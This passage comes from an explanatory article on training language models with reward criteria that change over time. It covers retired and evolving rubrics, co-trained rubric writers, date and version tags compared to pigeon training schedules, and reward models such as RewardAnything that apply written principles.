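The same language model wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, which could have favoured the method, but a small human test supported the scores. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority preferred the flaw-based method's script in 38 pairs and the fixed-criteria script in 13. Tian and colleagues' adaptation of the *DR Tulu* method scored 70.4, slightly below fixed criteria. Changing the criteria is therefore not enough to improve a model, although another team's adaptation is weak evidence against the original *DR Tulu* method.

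Retiring a criterion that every answer meets makes no difference at first, because it contributes nothing to the relative scores. But if the model later stops meeting it, the scores will no longer penalize the lapse. Tian and colleagues found that scripts still largely met the earlier requirements, but they trained for only two passes through the data. Keeping the initial criteria, as Shao and colleagues did, is safer for requirements that matter permanently.

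As with a percentile schedule, the amount of reward can be a misleading sign of progress. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) describes a model that writes criteria for its own reasoning and is rewarded for meeting them. This reward fell during training because the criteria became harder, but the model eventually outperformed a version whose criteria did not evolve and whose reward rose.

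Other systems train the writer of the criteria alongside the model. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the two against each other, while *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training one and the other, adjusting the timing as training proceeds. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that such systems risk feedback loops and drifting criteria. A criterion that only has to distinguish between the model's current answers can keep getting harder to meet without moving the model towards anything a person wants.

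### Telling the learner

The labels for the second answer don't conflict if each one includes the pass mark that the rater used, because the same answer can pass at 2 and fail at 3. In the earlier notation, feedback becomes $f(x_t, c_t)$ plus noise, where $c_t$ is the criterion in use. The function $f$ stays the same when the criterion changes, so even a stationary learner can represent it.

The simplest label to add is a date. Son and colleagues wrote the time step into each prompt and then trained with ordinary DPO, but this did not meaningfully improve performance in the test with changing national opinions. One likely reason is that a date doesn't indicate what has changed. The final test also used a time step that had never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate from earlier ones.

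Animal trainers can signal a change too. In a multiple schedule, a different light or sound accompanies each rule for earning food. A pigeon might earn food for pecking when the light is green but not when it is red. In a mixed schedule, the rules change in the same way without a signal, and the bird has to detect each change from whether pecking earns food. A signal helps only after the animal has experienced the rule that goes with it, so a light of a new colour reveals little about what now earns food. Dates have the same limitation, because each step has a new one.

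A version tag, such as "second edition of the instructions", is closer to the pigeon's two lights. Many labels share each tag, so a learner can find out what the tag means and keep the old labels without applying them to the new criterion. But the learner still has to use the first labels under a new edition to find out what that edition requires.

A written criterion can help before any such labels exist, because a language model may be able to apply it without first being rewarded under it. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that receives a principle in plain language along with the prompt and the answers. The principle might favour concise answers in one task and detailed examples in another. *R3* (2025) describes a similar model that scores answers using any written rubric.

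To test whether reward models can follow new principles, Yu and colleagues had ten language models answer prompts under 50 principles. Four other models ranked the answers, and 1,002 combined rankings remained after two people checked each one. Existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles, while RewardAnything adapted without retraining. This makes written criteria promising for changes of priority like InstructGPT's, where the ranking changes. The benchmark did not test whether a reward model can apply a stricter version of the same principle.

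*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that criteria written by a model can be incomplete or misleading, and recommends evaluating the criteria as well as the answers.

Giving the reward model a new criterion doesn't give it to the language model being trained. In the video-script experiment, the judge was given the rubric but the model writing the scripts was not. Like the dog, that model had to infer from its scores that covering the requested elements was no longer enough. A developer could also include the criterion in the language model's prompt. InstructGPT's developers suggested something similar for refusals, making them adjustable at the time of use because different applications carry different risks.
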